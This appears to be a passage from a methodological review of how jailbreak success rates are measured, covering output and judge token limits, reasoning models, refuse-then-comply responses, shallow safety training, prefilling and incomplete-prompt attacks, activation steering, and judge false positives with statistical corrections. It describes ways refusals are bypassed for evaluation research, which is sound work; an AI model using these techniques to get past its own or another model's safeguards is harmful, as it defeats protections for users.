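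Shukla and colleagues left commercial models out of this comparison because of the cost. Current frontier models can write much longer answers, and some may not reach the harmful detail until well after token 512. Results from smaller open models can't rule this out.

On this evidence, 512 tokens is probably enough to tell whether a model without a reasoning stage refuses or complies. It is a poor limit for judging how useful a long answer is, and a reasoning model may not reach its answer within 512 tokens.

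The main argument for a short limit is that it saves time. Shukla and colleagues estimate that with a 2,048-token limit, one model takes 60 to 80 hours to answer their full set of 11,279 requests under a single jailbreak, and that judging the responses takes about 30 more. But a model that refuses in 40 tokens stops there even when the limit is high, so raising the limit adds time only for responses that the lower limit would have cut off, which are also the ones whose outcome is least certain.

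### Limits in recent studies

Recent studies apply token limits at several stages of a test. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) introduced REINFORCE-GCG, an attack used in the repeated-sampling experiments described earlier. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) studied models that can run with more or less computation per token.

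*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) suppresses refusals by altering models' internal activations. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) examines how individual training examples affect refusal. The next table compares these studies' output limits with those discussed above.

| Study | Limit in tokens | What the limit applies to |
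|---|---|---|
| Shukla and colleagues | 2,048 | Each response |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 512 | Each response |
| Azizi and colleagues | 512 | Each response, including any reasoning |
| *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* | 512 | Each response, and the text the judge reads |
| | 128 | The text that guides the attack |
| Feng and colleagues | 500 | Responses from GPT-4.1-mini |
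| | 300 | Responses from Llama 3.1 8B |
| Habibi and colleagues | 30 | The text the judge reads |
| Marbut and colleagues | 25 | Responses used to choose attack settings |

Feng and colleagues used different output limits for their two models, which makes the models harder to compare. With a content judge, the 300-token limit can only lower Llama's ASR relative to a 500-token limit, so if Llama looks safer than GPT-4.1-mini, part of the difference may come from the limit. Comparing two attacks on the same model avoids this problem.

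Even when every attack is tested with the same output limit, the limit can favour one attack over another. If an attack places the request inside a story, the model may spend several hundred tokens setting the scene before it writes anything harmful. A more direct attack may get the same content within the first hundred tokens. A short limit would then make the first attack look weaker, even if both always succeed when the model is allowed to finish.

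#### Choosing an attack from 25-token outputs

Some studies use very short outputs to choose an attack before testing it fully. Without generating any text, Marbut and colleagues ranked many possible changes to a model's activations by how likely the model was to begin with a common refusal word and by how little each change disturbed its other predictions. They then generated 25 tokens for each of 25 harmful requests and kept the change with the highest ASR. They tested that change on 100 requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, without the 25-token limit.

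For one of their methods, they report ASRs from both stages for nine combinations of model and system prompt. The average ASR was about 58% for the best candidates in the 25-token test and 67% in the final test. The ASR rose in eight of the nine cases and fell from 56% to 28% in the other.

We would normally expect the score to fall, because the best of many candidates usually gets part of its score by luck. The rise is consistent with a content judge missing some harmful responses when it is given only 25 tokens. But the requests also changed between the two stages, and those in the second may have been easier to jailbreak.

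### How much of the response the judge reads

A tester can generate a complete response and still give the judge only part of it. The limit on how much the model generates and the limit on how much the judge reads are separate settings, and each can affect the attack success rate (ASR).

The tested model's output limit and the judge's input limit can cover different amounts of text even when both are 512 tokens, because the two models may have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* describes generating 512 tokens with the tested model and then cutting the text to 512 tokens as counted by the judge's tokenizer. If the judge's tokenizer splits the same text into 600 tokens, the judge receives only about the first 85% of it.

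That paper calls the resulting success rate "ASR@512", where 512 is a number of tokens. In work on repeated sampling, the same notation would mean the rate at which at least one of 512 attempts succeeds. Readers could therefore mistake a single-response result for one based on 512 attempts.

The attack itself uses a third limit. As it refines its prompt, its reward is based on the judge's harmfulness score for only the first 128 tokens of the response. A response whose harmful detail starts at token 200 would earn little or no reward, even though the final test would count it as a success. The attack may therefore favour prompts that produce harmful content early.

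#### Asking the judge to guess

Habibi and colleagues used the shortest reading limit. When they classified responses from models they had retrained, they gave the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, only the first 30 tokens. They told it to count a response as compliance even if the model first refuses and later overrides its refusal. The judge can rarely see this happen within 30 tokens, so they asked it to decide whether the response is more likely a refusal or compliance.

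This request changes the direction of the error. In the worked example, a content judge that looks for harmful material in the first 30 tokens of the four responses finds none and reports an ASR of 0%. A judge that guesses the outcome from the opening would probably count the second and third responses as compliance and report 50%. It would make the same mistakes as phrase matching at 50 tokens, even though it is a capable language model with detailed instructions.

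Habibi and colleagues studied refusal rather than measuring a jailbreak, and their main set of 11,000 labels came from complete responses. The 30-token limit matters mostly for their comparison of retrained models. In that comparison, removing some training examples improved accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, so errors on a few percent of responses could affect the conclusion.

Their training method probably made such errors less common. They began every refusal in the training data with "I can't provide this", so when a retrained model refuses, the refusal is likely to appear within the first 30 tokens. Those tokens would be less informative for a model without this training.

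In the original model, about 88% of refusals matched the phrase "I can't". They also used the probability that a response would open with that phrase to predict whether the model would refuse. The prediction scored 0.764 on a balanced sample of requests, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is clearly better than guessing, but far from reliable enough to replace reading the response.

Azizi and colleagues also used a measure that requires no generated text. They compared the probability of one fixed sentence that begins to comply with that of one fixed refusal. For the model Ouro-1.4B-Thinking at its normal setting, the complying sentence was more likely on 40.5% of harmful requests, but only 3.8% of the model's generated responses gave real help. Output limits and judge errors can't affect the probability comparison, so it is useful for detecting a shift in the model's tendency to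 refuse, but it would greatly overstate an ASR.

#### Judging an unfinished answer

A judge also needs a rule for responses that stop in the middle. Marbut and colleagues used three labels: refusal, full response, and non-response for text that neither refuses nor addresses the request. They told their judge, GPT-4o, to count a cut-off response as a full response if the part before the cut was coherent, on topic and substantive.

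Some responses stop before it is clear how to classify them. Six people labelled a sample of about 750 responses with the same instructions, and agreed with the judge on 81.1% of them. About two-thirds of the disagreements were between full response and non-response. Marbut and colleagues read these cases and found that the token limit caused much of the ambiguity, because reviewers couldn't tell whether an unfinished response was about to give the harmful content or avoid it.

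The judge labelled 56 responses as full that the human reviewer considered non-responses, and did the reverse with 39. Because these disagreements partly cancelled out, the overall ASR in this sample was about 55% according to the judge and 51% according to the reviewers, even though they disagreed about the success of roughly 15% of the individual responses. Two overall ASRs can therefore be similar even when many of the individual judgements are uncertain.

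### When reasoning uses up the limit

A reasoning model can reach the output limit before it answers, because its reasoning tokens may count towards the limit even if the user never sees them. Azizi and colleagues allowed 512 tokens per response and found that some models used them all for reasoning and never reached an answer.

If the tester passes only the final answer to the judge, the judge receives an empty text. The verdict then depends on the type of judge, not on what the model would have answered. Phrase matching counts the empty text as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, while a content judge counts it as a failure because it contains nothing harmful.

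Suppose a tester sends 100 requests to a reasoning model. It refuses 30, gives harmful answers to 10 and reaches the output limit on the other 60 before it answers.

| How the tester scores the 60 empty answers | ASR |
|---|---|
| As successes (phrase matching) | 70% |
| As failures (content judge) | 10% |
| Leaves them out | 25% |

Leaving out the 60 unfinished answers assumes that the model would have complied with those requests at the same rate as the others. If the model refuses obviously harmful requests quickly and reasons for longer before complying, the missing answers would include a larger share of harmful ones, and 25% would be too low. If it reasons longest before refusing, 25% would be too high.

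Giving the judge the model's reasoning as well as its answer creates other errors. A model may write "I can't help with this" in its reasoning and then comply, and phrase matching would count that response as a refusal. It may also work through harmful details in its reasoning and then refuse, and a content judge could count that response as a successful jailbreak. Whether the second case is a real safety failure depends on whether users can read the reasoning.

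#### How to score an empty answer

The right score for an empty answer depends on why it is empty, and the stop label that many systems return with each response can help identify the reason. If the model ended its turn without writing anything, or a safety classifier declined the request, the user would have received nothing harmful, so the tester should count the attack as a failure.

If a response reaches the test's output limit before the model gives an answer, the outcome of the jailbreak attempt is unknown. The tester should rerun the prompt with enough room for both the reasoning and the answer, unless the product has the same limit. In that case, the product's users would also get an empty answer, so the attempt counts as a failure, although a later increase in the product's limit could change the result.

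If the tester can't rerun the test, they can report a range. In the example above, the ASR with complete answers would be between 10%, if none of the 60 unfinished responses became harmful, and 70%, if all of them did. The tester can conclude little from a range that wide. If only 2 of 100 responses were empty, the range would be 2 points wide and the tester could reasonably ignore the problem.

Empty answers also reduce the number of complete responses in a repeated-sampling test. If each complete response has a 10% chance of being harmful, ten of them give a 65% chance of at least one harmful answer. If six of the ten reach the output limit while the model is still reasoning, only four complete responses remain, and the chance falls to 34%. A tester who reports this as an any-of-10 rate would make the model look much safer than it is.

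#### Forcing an answer

Some researchers avoid empty answers by limiting or skipping the reasoning. Marbut and colleagues made GPT-OSS 20B go straight to its final answer, because their first selection step relied on the probability of refusal words at the start of the response. They therefore tested the model without the reasoning it normally uses to decide whether to refuse, and the ASR might be different with reasoning.

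Azizi and colleagues instead limited the length of the reasoning, inserted the marker that ends it, and scored only the answer that followed. They compared this "forced answer" method with ordinary generation limited to 512 tokens. In a third method, they shortened the forced answers so that each request's answers were the same length at every setting.

The tested models process each token by running the same block of layers in a loop, normally four times. Running fewer loops is faster but made the models less likely to refuse. This effect was measured using the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. A score near 100 points means the model refuses nearly all harmful requests and almost no harmless ones, while zero means it refuses both equally often.

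| Model and setting | Ordinary generation | Forced answer | Equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, one loop | −4.0 points | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, four loops | 82.3 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, one loop | 44.7 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, four loops | 83.5 | 84.8 | 83.5 |

Forcing an answer hardly changed the result at four loops but raised it by about 14 to 16 points at one loop. Under ordinary generation, the smaller model appeared to refuse harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones. Unfinished reasoning may explain part of the difference, but the models also produced the most garbled text at one loop, so the output limit can't explain all of it.

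For each request, the equal-length method cuts the answers at every setting to the length of the shortest one. This prevents length from explaining a difference between settings, but it may also remove the harmful content that an ASR test is meant to find. If a model refuses in 40 tokens at four loops and writes a 400-token harmful answer at one loop, the judge sees only the first 40 tokens of the harmful answer.

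## Responses that change course between refusal and compliance

Testers can misjudge a response that switches between refusal and compliance if they read only its opening or only look for refusal phrases.

### Three kinds of mixed response

A *refuse-then-comply* response opens with a refusal and later supplies the harmful content. A *comply-then-refuse* response gives part of an answer, then refuses. In a *disclaimer* response, the model gives the harmful content along with warnings but never declines.

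The annotation rules in *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced moderation tools, count responses that refuse and then comply, and responses with disclaimers, as compliance. Mazeika and colleagues also accept answers with warnings, provided the model still does what the request asked.

A comply-then-refuse response is harder to classify, because the verdict depends on how much of the answer the model gave before refusing. A model that stops after "Sure, here are the steps" has given the user nothing useful. If it refuses only after writing the steps, the refusal comes too late, especially in a product that displays text as the model writes it.

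A grader can judge all three by deleting the refusals and warnings and checking whether the remaining text gives the user what they asked for.

### Hard cases

Suppose a user asks for an email that would trick someone into revealing their bank password, and the response opens with "I can't help with that."

| What follows the refusal | Successful jailbreak? |
|---|---|
| Advice on recognising such emails | No |
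| The same advice, with a complete and convincing sample email | Yes |
| A story in which a character sends such an email, without its text | No |
| A story that includes the full text of the email | Yes |
| One vague sentence about how such emails work | No |

Published rules support these verdicts. The judge instructions in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) count safety warnings without the requested content as a refusal. The *WildGuard* rules count an answer hidden in a story as compliance. Mazeika and colleagues do not count vague or very short instances of the harmful behaviour, or responses that only discuss it. For code requests, they require actual code, so a refusal followed by a description of how the program would work is a failed attack.

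Judges are most likely to get the second row wrong. The response refuses, its stated purpose is protective, and most of its text is harmless, but the user can copy the email and send it.

*WildGuard* counts a response as a refusal if it helps with some parts of a request and declines others, while *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* counts partial compliance as compliance if it includes harmful details. A response that gives the harmful half of an answer and declines the rest could therefore be a refusal under the first rule and compliance under the second. The second rule is better for measuring attack success rate, because the user still receives the harmful half. The first makes more sense for *WildGuard*, which labels refusal separately from harmfulness.

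A response can also avoid the request without refusing. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, uses "partial compliance" to mean giving general information that the user can't act on, without apologizing or refusing. A content judge should count this as a failed attack, but refusal-phrase matching counts it as a success. The term refers to harmless responses in this study and harmful ones in the judge instructions above, so published rates of partial compliance aren't comparable unless the definitions match.

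### Why the opening matters so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes how a response begins. They compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models, which had no safety training. They gave both versions harmful answers to 330 requests and measured how much their next-token probabilities differed at each position, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

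$$D = \sum_v P_{\text{trained}}(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{trained}}(v)}{P_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

The divergence between the safety-trained model's and the base model's next-token probabilities is zero if both give every token the same probability, and grows as those probabilities differ. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

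Training can stop there because the probability of a harmful response is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Reducing the first factor to almost zero makes the whole response very unlikely, even if the second factor is still close to 1. The model then looks safe in ordinary tests but has little protection if its response starts differently.

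Qi and colleagues tested how the opening of a response affects the rest by writing the first tokens themselves and letting the model continue. The base Llama model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of requests with no forced opening, 14.4% when the response had to start with "I apologize", and 2.1% when it had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The safety-trained models gave no harmful responses after any of the refusal openings tested. When the safety-trained Llama model had to begin with five tokens of a harmful answer, 42.1% of its responses were harmful. This rose to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

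The opening strongly influenced the outcome but didn't determine it. Even when responses began with 40 harmful tokens, the judge did not count 43% of them as harmful. Refusals continued mostly because text that starts with a refusal usually goes on that way, a pattern even the base models had learned. If a prompt or further training breaks that pattern, a model with shallow safety training may have little else to keep it from complying.

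The effect on an ASR is easy to calculate. Let a be the probability that a response opens with a refusal, b the probability that it turns harmful after a refusing opening, and c the probability that it is harmful after a complying one. The probability of a harmful response is then

$$p = ab + (1-a)c$$

Suppose 90% of responses open with a refusal, and half of the other 10% stay compliant to the end. If every refusal holds, the true success rate is 5%. If 70% of the refusals later turn into compliance, it is 68%. A tester who classifies responses by their openings would report 10% in both cases, which is twice the true rate in the first and less than a sixth of it in the second.

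#### Training a model to change course

Qi and colleagues then trained the Llama model to switch to a refusal after starting a harmful answer. They used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. The model learned to refuse immediately half the time and after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half.

After this training, 4.5% of responses were harmful following a 40-token harmful opening, down from 57.0%. On the same 330 requests, the success rate of an attack that samples responses under varied decoding settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. This supports the idea that sampling often succeeds by getting past the first few tokens.

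The training produces comply-then-refuse responses by design, and these are harder for the judge to score. A response that breaks off after ten harmful tokens is probably useless to an attacker, but one that breaks off after 100 may not be.

Later work found that most models rarely recover without such training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) forced a range of models to begin their responses with up to 2,500 harmful tokens. A 25-token opening reduced refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, including for gpt-oss, OpenAI's openly available model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token opening. With a 500-token opening, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of requests on any of four benchmarks, while a version trained to recover refused 47% to 61%.

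These figures probably understate recovery. Zhang and colleagues looked for stock refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so they missed models that refused later or that steered away from the harmful content without using such a phrase. The openings also came from a model that the researchers had trained to be harmful, so the results show how models continue after a harmful opening but don't measure how often they produce one themselves.

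The depth of safety training also varies with the method, so results from Llama 2 may not hold for a current model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly a standard method and one that trains in stages suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 for the standard method and 9.0 for the staged one.

### How judges handle refuse-then-comply responses

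Mazeika and colleagues tested whether judges can recognise a harmful answer that follows a refusal. They prompted a model without the usual refusal training to refuse each HarmBench request and then do what it asked. A good judge should count these responses as successes.

They also built two sets that a good judge should count as failures. One contained random harmless text, and the other contained harmful answers to the wrong request. The table gives each judge's accuracy:

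| Judge | Refuses, then complies | Harmless text | Answers a different harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | 45.2% | 28.2% | 35.2% |
| Llama Guard, a moderation model | 50.8% | 99.0% | 72.8% |
| GPTFuzz, a small trained classifier | 68.9% | 96.3% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 with the PAIR attack's judging instructions | 89.0% | 100.0% | 78.7% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 95.7% | 98.0% | 93.4% |

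The other two sets matter because a judge that labeled every response a success would score 100% on the first. HarmBench's classifier did well on all three, so its 95.7% doesn't come from labeling every response harmful.

Phrase matching's score of 45.2% is surprisingly high, because it would have scored zero if every response had opened with a refusal phrase on the list. Presumably many refusals used other wording, or the uncensored model sometimes skipped the refusal. Phrase matching could score even lower on a model that always refuses in the same stock words.

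The test also used artificial responses. A model told to refuse and then comply may switch abruptly from a clear refusal to a clear answer. A response that drifts from a refusal into general information and then into harmful detail would probably be harder to judge. HarmBench's classifier may have had a further advantage, because its training data included responses generated from templates that the researchers wrote, and some of these may have resembled the test cases.

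### A code model that refused and then complied

Fine-tuning on harmful examples can leave a model that still opens with refusals but goes on to comply. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, measured this in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a model for writing code, after training it on harmful examples from a dataset called CyberStrike. They took 110 HarmBench requests and grouped them by the probability that the fine-tuned model would open with a refusal:

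| Probability of a refusing opening | Requests | Refused, then gave harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 (90.0%) |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 (76.5%) |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 (68.8%) |

Of the 110 requests, 83 (75%) led to a refuse-then-comply response. Even when the model was almost certain to open with a refusal, more than two-thirds of the requests ended in harmful content. A tester who measured only the probability of opening with a refusal would have thought this model fairly safe.

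These counts don't apply to the model that Qwen released. The three groups add up to all 110 requests, so no request in the sample had a probability of a refusing opening below 0.3. The sample may therefore be a selected subset, since the study's main HarmBench test used 198 requests. The first group has only ten requests, so the apparent decline from 90% to 69% could easily be due to chance.

For comparison, before any harmful training, 8.1% of the original model's responses in the 198-request test were harmful. Refuse-then-comply responses are a subset of these, so they made up at most 8.1% of the total.

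The study's judge, another language model, scored each response from 1 to 5. If a response opened with a refusal and then gave harmful content, the judge scored the later part. In the study's ASRs, a score of 3 or higher counted as a success, and a 3 covers responses that engage with the request without clearly severe harm. If the same threshold applies to the 83 responses, some of them may have been fairly mild.

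### Refusals that wait for the end of a sentence

A model may also give harmful content first and refuse only when it reaches a natural stopping point. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, studied prompts that stop mid-sentence. They compared 210 complete harmful questions with versions of each that ended in a comma or in a short phrase the model would have to continue.

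When the models refused an unfinished prompt, they usually completed the harmful sentence first. A refusal in the middle of a sentence would be ungrammatical, and models learn from text in which sentences are normally finished. After the full stop, they can switch to a refusal. Adding an instruction to continue the sentence delayed the refusal further.

Kim and colleagues measured the delay with the "refusal distance", the number of tokens generated before a refusal begins, provided that those tokens are harmful. It equals r − 1, where r is the position of the first refusal phrase, as defined in the previous section. A short output limit is more likely to cut off the refusal when this distance is long.

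Scoring a response by its content requires deciding whether one harmful sentence makes it a successful jailbreak. Kim and colleagues used a very lenient threshold, counting any harmfulness score above 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 as a success, although under their judge's instructions, responses scoring up to 0.2 contain no harmful content. At this threshold, 26.4% of complete prompts and 38.4% of unfinished ones succeeded. Raising it to 0.5 lowered the rates to 13.8% and 25.0%. The absolute rates depend heavily on the threshold, but the percentage-point gap between complete and unfinished prompts hardly changes.

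The format of the prompt matters more. Chat products wrap each message in a template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Without these markers, the model receives plain text and may simply carry on with the user's sentence. Kim and colleagues tested two models both ways:

| Model and format | Complete prompts | Unfinished prompts |
|---|---|---|
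| Llama 3.1 8B, no template | 32.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat template | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, no template | 24.3% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, chat template | 42.4% | 65.5% |

With the template, unfinished prompts gained almost nothing on Llama but 23 points on Qwen. Leaving out the template therefore does not fully explain the weakness, but someone using Llama through an ordinary chat product would be much less likely to encounter it than the result without a template suggests.

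### How often unmodified models change course

There doesn't seem to be a published general rate of refuse-then-comply responses for current models without harmful fine-tuning. The nearest figure comes from *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classified how models refuse. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partially in 4%, and a safety filter blocked another 2%. Total compliance ranged from 8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 38% for Qwen3 32B with reasoning.

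The 4% does not estimate the refuse-then-comply rate, because a partial answer need not contain a refusal, and a response that refuses and then answers completely could fall under full compliance. If the classification caught every response that complied after refusing, such responses made up at most 21% of the total and possibly close to zero. The share would also differ between attacks, since a prompt that asks for both a refusal and an answer should produce far more of these responses than a plain request.

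Estimating how often responses switch between refusal and compliance requires labels for both refusal and harmful content, preferably with the position of each. Some moderation datasets come close. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) presents FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 responses in which every word is labeled. Its 12,677 harmful responses to harmful prompts average about 416 words. About 46% of their sentences and 33% of their words are labeled harmful, and the harmful words are spread roughly evenly from start to finish.

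The choice of output limit depends on where the first harmful word appears, which an even spread doesn't show. Results from a monitor that Li and colleagues trained on these labels suggest that it may appear early. The monitor read, on average, only the first 18% of a response, yet classified responses almost as well as a system that read them in full. For a response of 416 words, that is about 75 words. But many of the harmful responses came from an uncensored model, which is unlikely to refuse first. Harmful content may appear much later in responses from an ordinary model, particularly if they open with a long refusal.

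The labels are also approximate. A language model marked whole sentences as harmful, and a program then labelled the nouns, verbs and other content words in those sentences. An ordinary word in a harmful sentence gets the same label as the key detail, so the labels show where the first harmful sentence is, but not exactly where the response becomes useful to an attacker.

The moderation models in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) assess harmfulness and refusal separately, and one version updates its safety label with each new token. If a response is flagged as both harmful and a refusal, the model may have refused and then complied, complied and then refused, or answered one part of the request and declined another, so someone would still have to check the order.

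*Kelp* (2025) introduces a benchmark for monitors that read a response as the model writes it. It contains 268,000 prompts and responses, all produced by the models the monitors are meant to protect, so it avoids FineHarm's reliance on an uncensored model. But the researchers generated the responses with sampling turned off, so a count of mixed responses in it could miss changes of course that happen only when sampling is on.

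## Judge errors that grow with the number of responses

Sampling more responses to each request makes the judge more likely to label at least one harmless response harmful, as well as making the tested model more likely to produce a harmful one. In an any-of-n test, one such mistake in a hundred judged responses can raise the ASR as much as a real jailbreak.

### How false positives accumulate

Let f be the judge's false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses that it flags as harmful. If a model gives n harmless responses to a request and the judge errs independently on each, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, by the any-of-n formula. With f = 1% and n = 100, this chance is 63%.

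| False-positive rate | 1 response | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

With one response per request, a 1% false-positive rate adds at most one percentage point to the ASR, which most testers could ignore. Keeping the false any-of-100 rate below 5% requires a false-positive rate below about 0.05%. To show that a judge is this accurate, a tester would need about 5,800 harmless responses in a row without a false positive, but most validation studies use a few hundred labels.

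Missed jailbreaks tend to matter less as n grows. If five of a request's 100 responses are harmful and the judge recognises each one 60% of the time, it has about a 1% chance of missing all five. Repeated sampling therefore compensates for many of the judge's misses but adds false alarms, so judge errors raise an any-of-n rate more often than they lower it.

### Errors that repeat within a request

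The 63% figure assumes that the judge's errors are independent and equally likely for every request. In practice, a model often refuses a request in nearly the same words each time, and a judge that reads one of these refusals correctly will probably read the others correctly too. Another request might produce a hundred harmless crime stories, many of which the judge flags. The next table shows three ways in which an average false-positive rate of 1% could be spread across requests:

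| False-positive rate by request | False any-of-100 rate |
|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 63% |
| 10% for a tenth of the requests, 0% for the rest | 10% |
| 100% for one request in a hundred, 0% for the rest | 1% |

For a given average f, the calculation that assumes independent errors gives the worst case. A tester must count false positives separately for each request to tell how far below that a real judge's error falls.

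However, errors concentrated on a few requests are harder to filter out. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If f is 1% for every request, requiring three flags among 100 responses cuts the false success rate from 63% to 8%. If the errors fall on a tenth of the requests, as in the second row, the rate stays at 10%.

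Requiring three flags also removes real jailbreaks. A request with a 1% chance of a harmful response, scored by a perfect judge, would reach three flags in 100 responses only 8% of the time. Flag counts look the same whether the model is harmful 1% of the time or the judge is wrong 1% of the time, so someone has to read the flagged responses to tell which it is.

### One hundred responses to each unmodified request

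Nguyen and colleagues show how much the judge can matter in a repeated-sampling test. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, without any jailbreak, at temperature 0.8. The first column below comes from their main benchmark, which used the same model and requests but only one response per request.

| Judge | 1 response | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | 0% | 100% |
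| Classifier trained on human preferences | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B with the StrongREJECT instructions | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual review | – | about 42% |

The 100% figure means only that every request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. If 5% of the model's responses lacked such a phrase, there would be a 74% chance of reaching 100% on the 50 requests, even if every response were harmless. Nguyen and colleagues looked at examples and found incoherent text that contained words from the request.

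False positives could in principle also explain the other two results. For a completely harmless model, a judge false-positive rate of 0.7% would produce an any-of-100 rate of 50%, and a false-positive rate of 1.6% would produce 80%. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure their judges' error rates.

The manual review is the best evidence that many of the successes were real. The reviewer found at least one successful response for 21 of the 50 requests, or about 42%, and largely agreed with the Qwen3 judge about the cases it had flagged. But the reviewer relied on personal judgement instead of written criteria, and Nguyen and colleagues call the figure an informal observation. Even if every decision was right, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 28% to 57%.

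Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful responses unlikely without eliminating them, so repeated sampling eventually produces them. Alternatively, sampling may produce more incoherent text, some of which the judge wrongly counts as successful jailbreaks. They lean towards the first explanation but present it as a hypothesis.

The experiment can't settle the question, partly because the paper doesn't report how many of the 100 responses the judges flagged for each request. It is also unclear whether the Qwen3 judge scored all 100 responses or only one that another model had selected. If it scored only one, it may have missed some harmful responses. It would help to have blind labels for a random sample of flagged and unflagged responses, and to repeat the experiment on a current model.

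### Correcting a measured rate

If a tester knows the judge's error rates, they can estimate the true per-response rate. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful responses that it flags, and q the share of all responses that it flags. In these symbols, the earlier formula for an imperfect judge's measured rate is

$$q = s\,p + f(1-p)$$

Expanding the right-hand side gives q = f + (s − f)p. Subtracting f and dividing by s − f then gives

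$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose a judge with a false-positive rate of 3% and a sensitivity of 90% flags 5% of responses. The corrected rate is (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.9 − 0.03), or 2.3%, so more than half of the flagged responses were harmless.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to language models that act as judges. They show that the uncorrected rate is too high when p is below f / (f + 1 − s) and too low when p is above it. For the judge in this example, that threshold is 23%. The uncorrected rate would therefore be too high for a model that complies 2% of the time and too low for one that complies 60% of the time, making the two models look more alike than they are.

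The correction is very sensitive to f when harmful responses are rare. With q = 5% and s = 90%:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected per-response rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% |
| 2% | 3.4% |
| 3% | 2.3% |
| 4% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 0% |

If f were 6%, the formula would give a negative rate. Sensitivity matters much less here, because lowering s from 90% to 80% raises the corrected rate only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

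A tester has to estimate f from harmless responses that people have labelled. If the judge wrongly flags 3 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from 0.6% to 8.5%, and the corrected rate could be from zero to 4.9%. With 30 false positives among 1,000 harmless responses, the range for the corrected rate narrows to 0.8% to 3.4%.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate that includes all three sources of uncertainty:

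$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{N} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s-f)^2}$$

N is the number of responses in the test, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people labelled. With 10,000 test responses and 100 labels of each kind, the standard error in the example is 1.9 percentage points, almost as large as the 2.3% estimate. About 98% of the variance comes from uncertainty about f. Generating another 10,000 responses would barely reduce the standard error, while labelling 900 more harmless responses would cut it to about 0.7 points.

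In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the interval for the corrected difference between two experimental conditions ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points with 48 labelled examples per condition, so the data couldn't show which condition had the higher rate.

#### Correcting an any-of-n rate

The per-response values of f and s don't work for an any-of-n rate, because they describe how the judge rates a single response rather than all n. The tester needs the chance that the judge flags at least one of a request's n responses when none is harmful, and the same chance when at least one is.

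For example, suppose a test reports an any-of-100 rate of 70%, and the judge flags 1% of harmless responses (f) and 90% of harmful ones (s). Assume also that errors are independent and each successful request has exactly one harmful response. A request with no harmful response has a 63.4% chance of being flagged, and one with a harmful response has a 96.3% chance. The corrected rate is (0.700 − 0.634) / (0.963 − 0.634), or 20%. If f is really 0.8%, the corrected rate is 37%, and if f is 1.2%, it is zero. No ordinary validation study could distinguish these values of f. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the entire procedure, including the selection among many responses, not just the judge's verdicts on single responses.

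#### Reusing error rates from another model

A judge's error rates can differ between models, as in the worked example by Chouldechova and colleagues, so values of f and s measured on one model may not hold for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this using exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a value of s − f of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, which is close to guessing.

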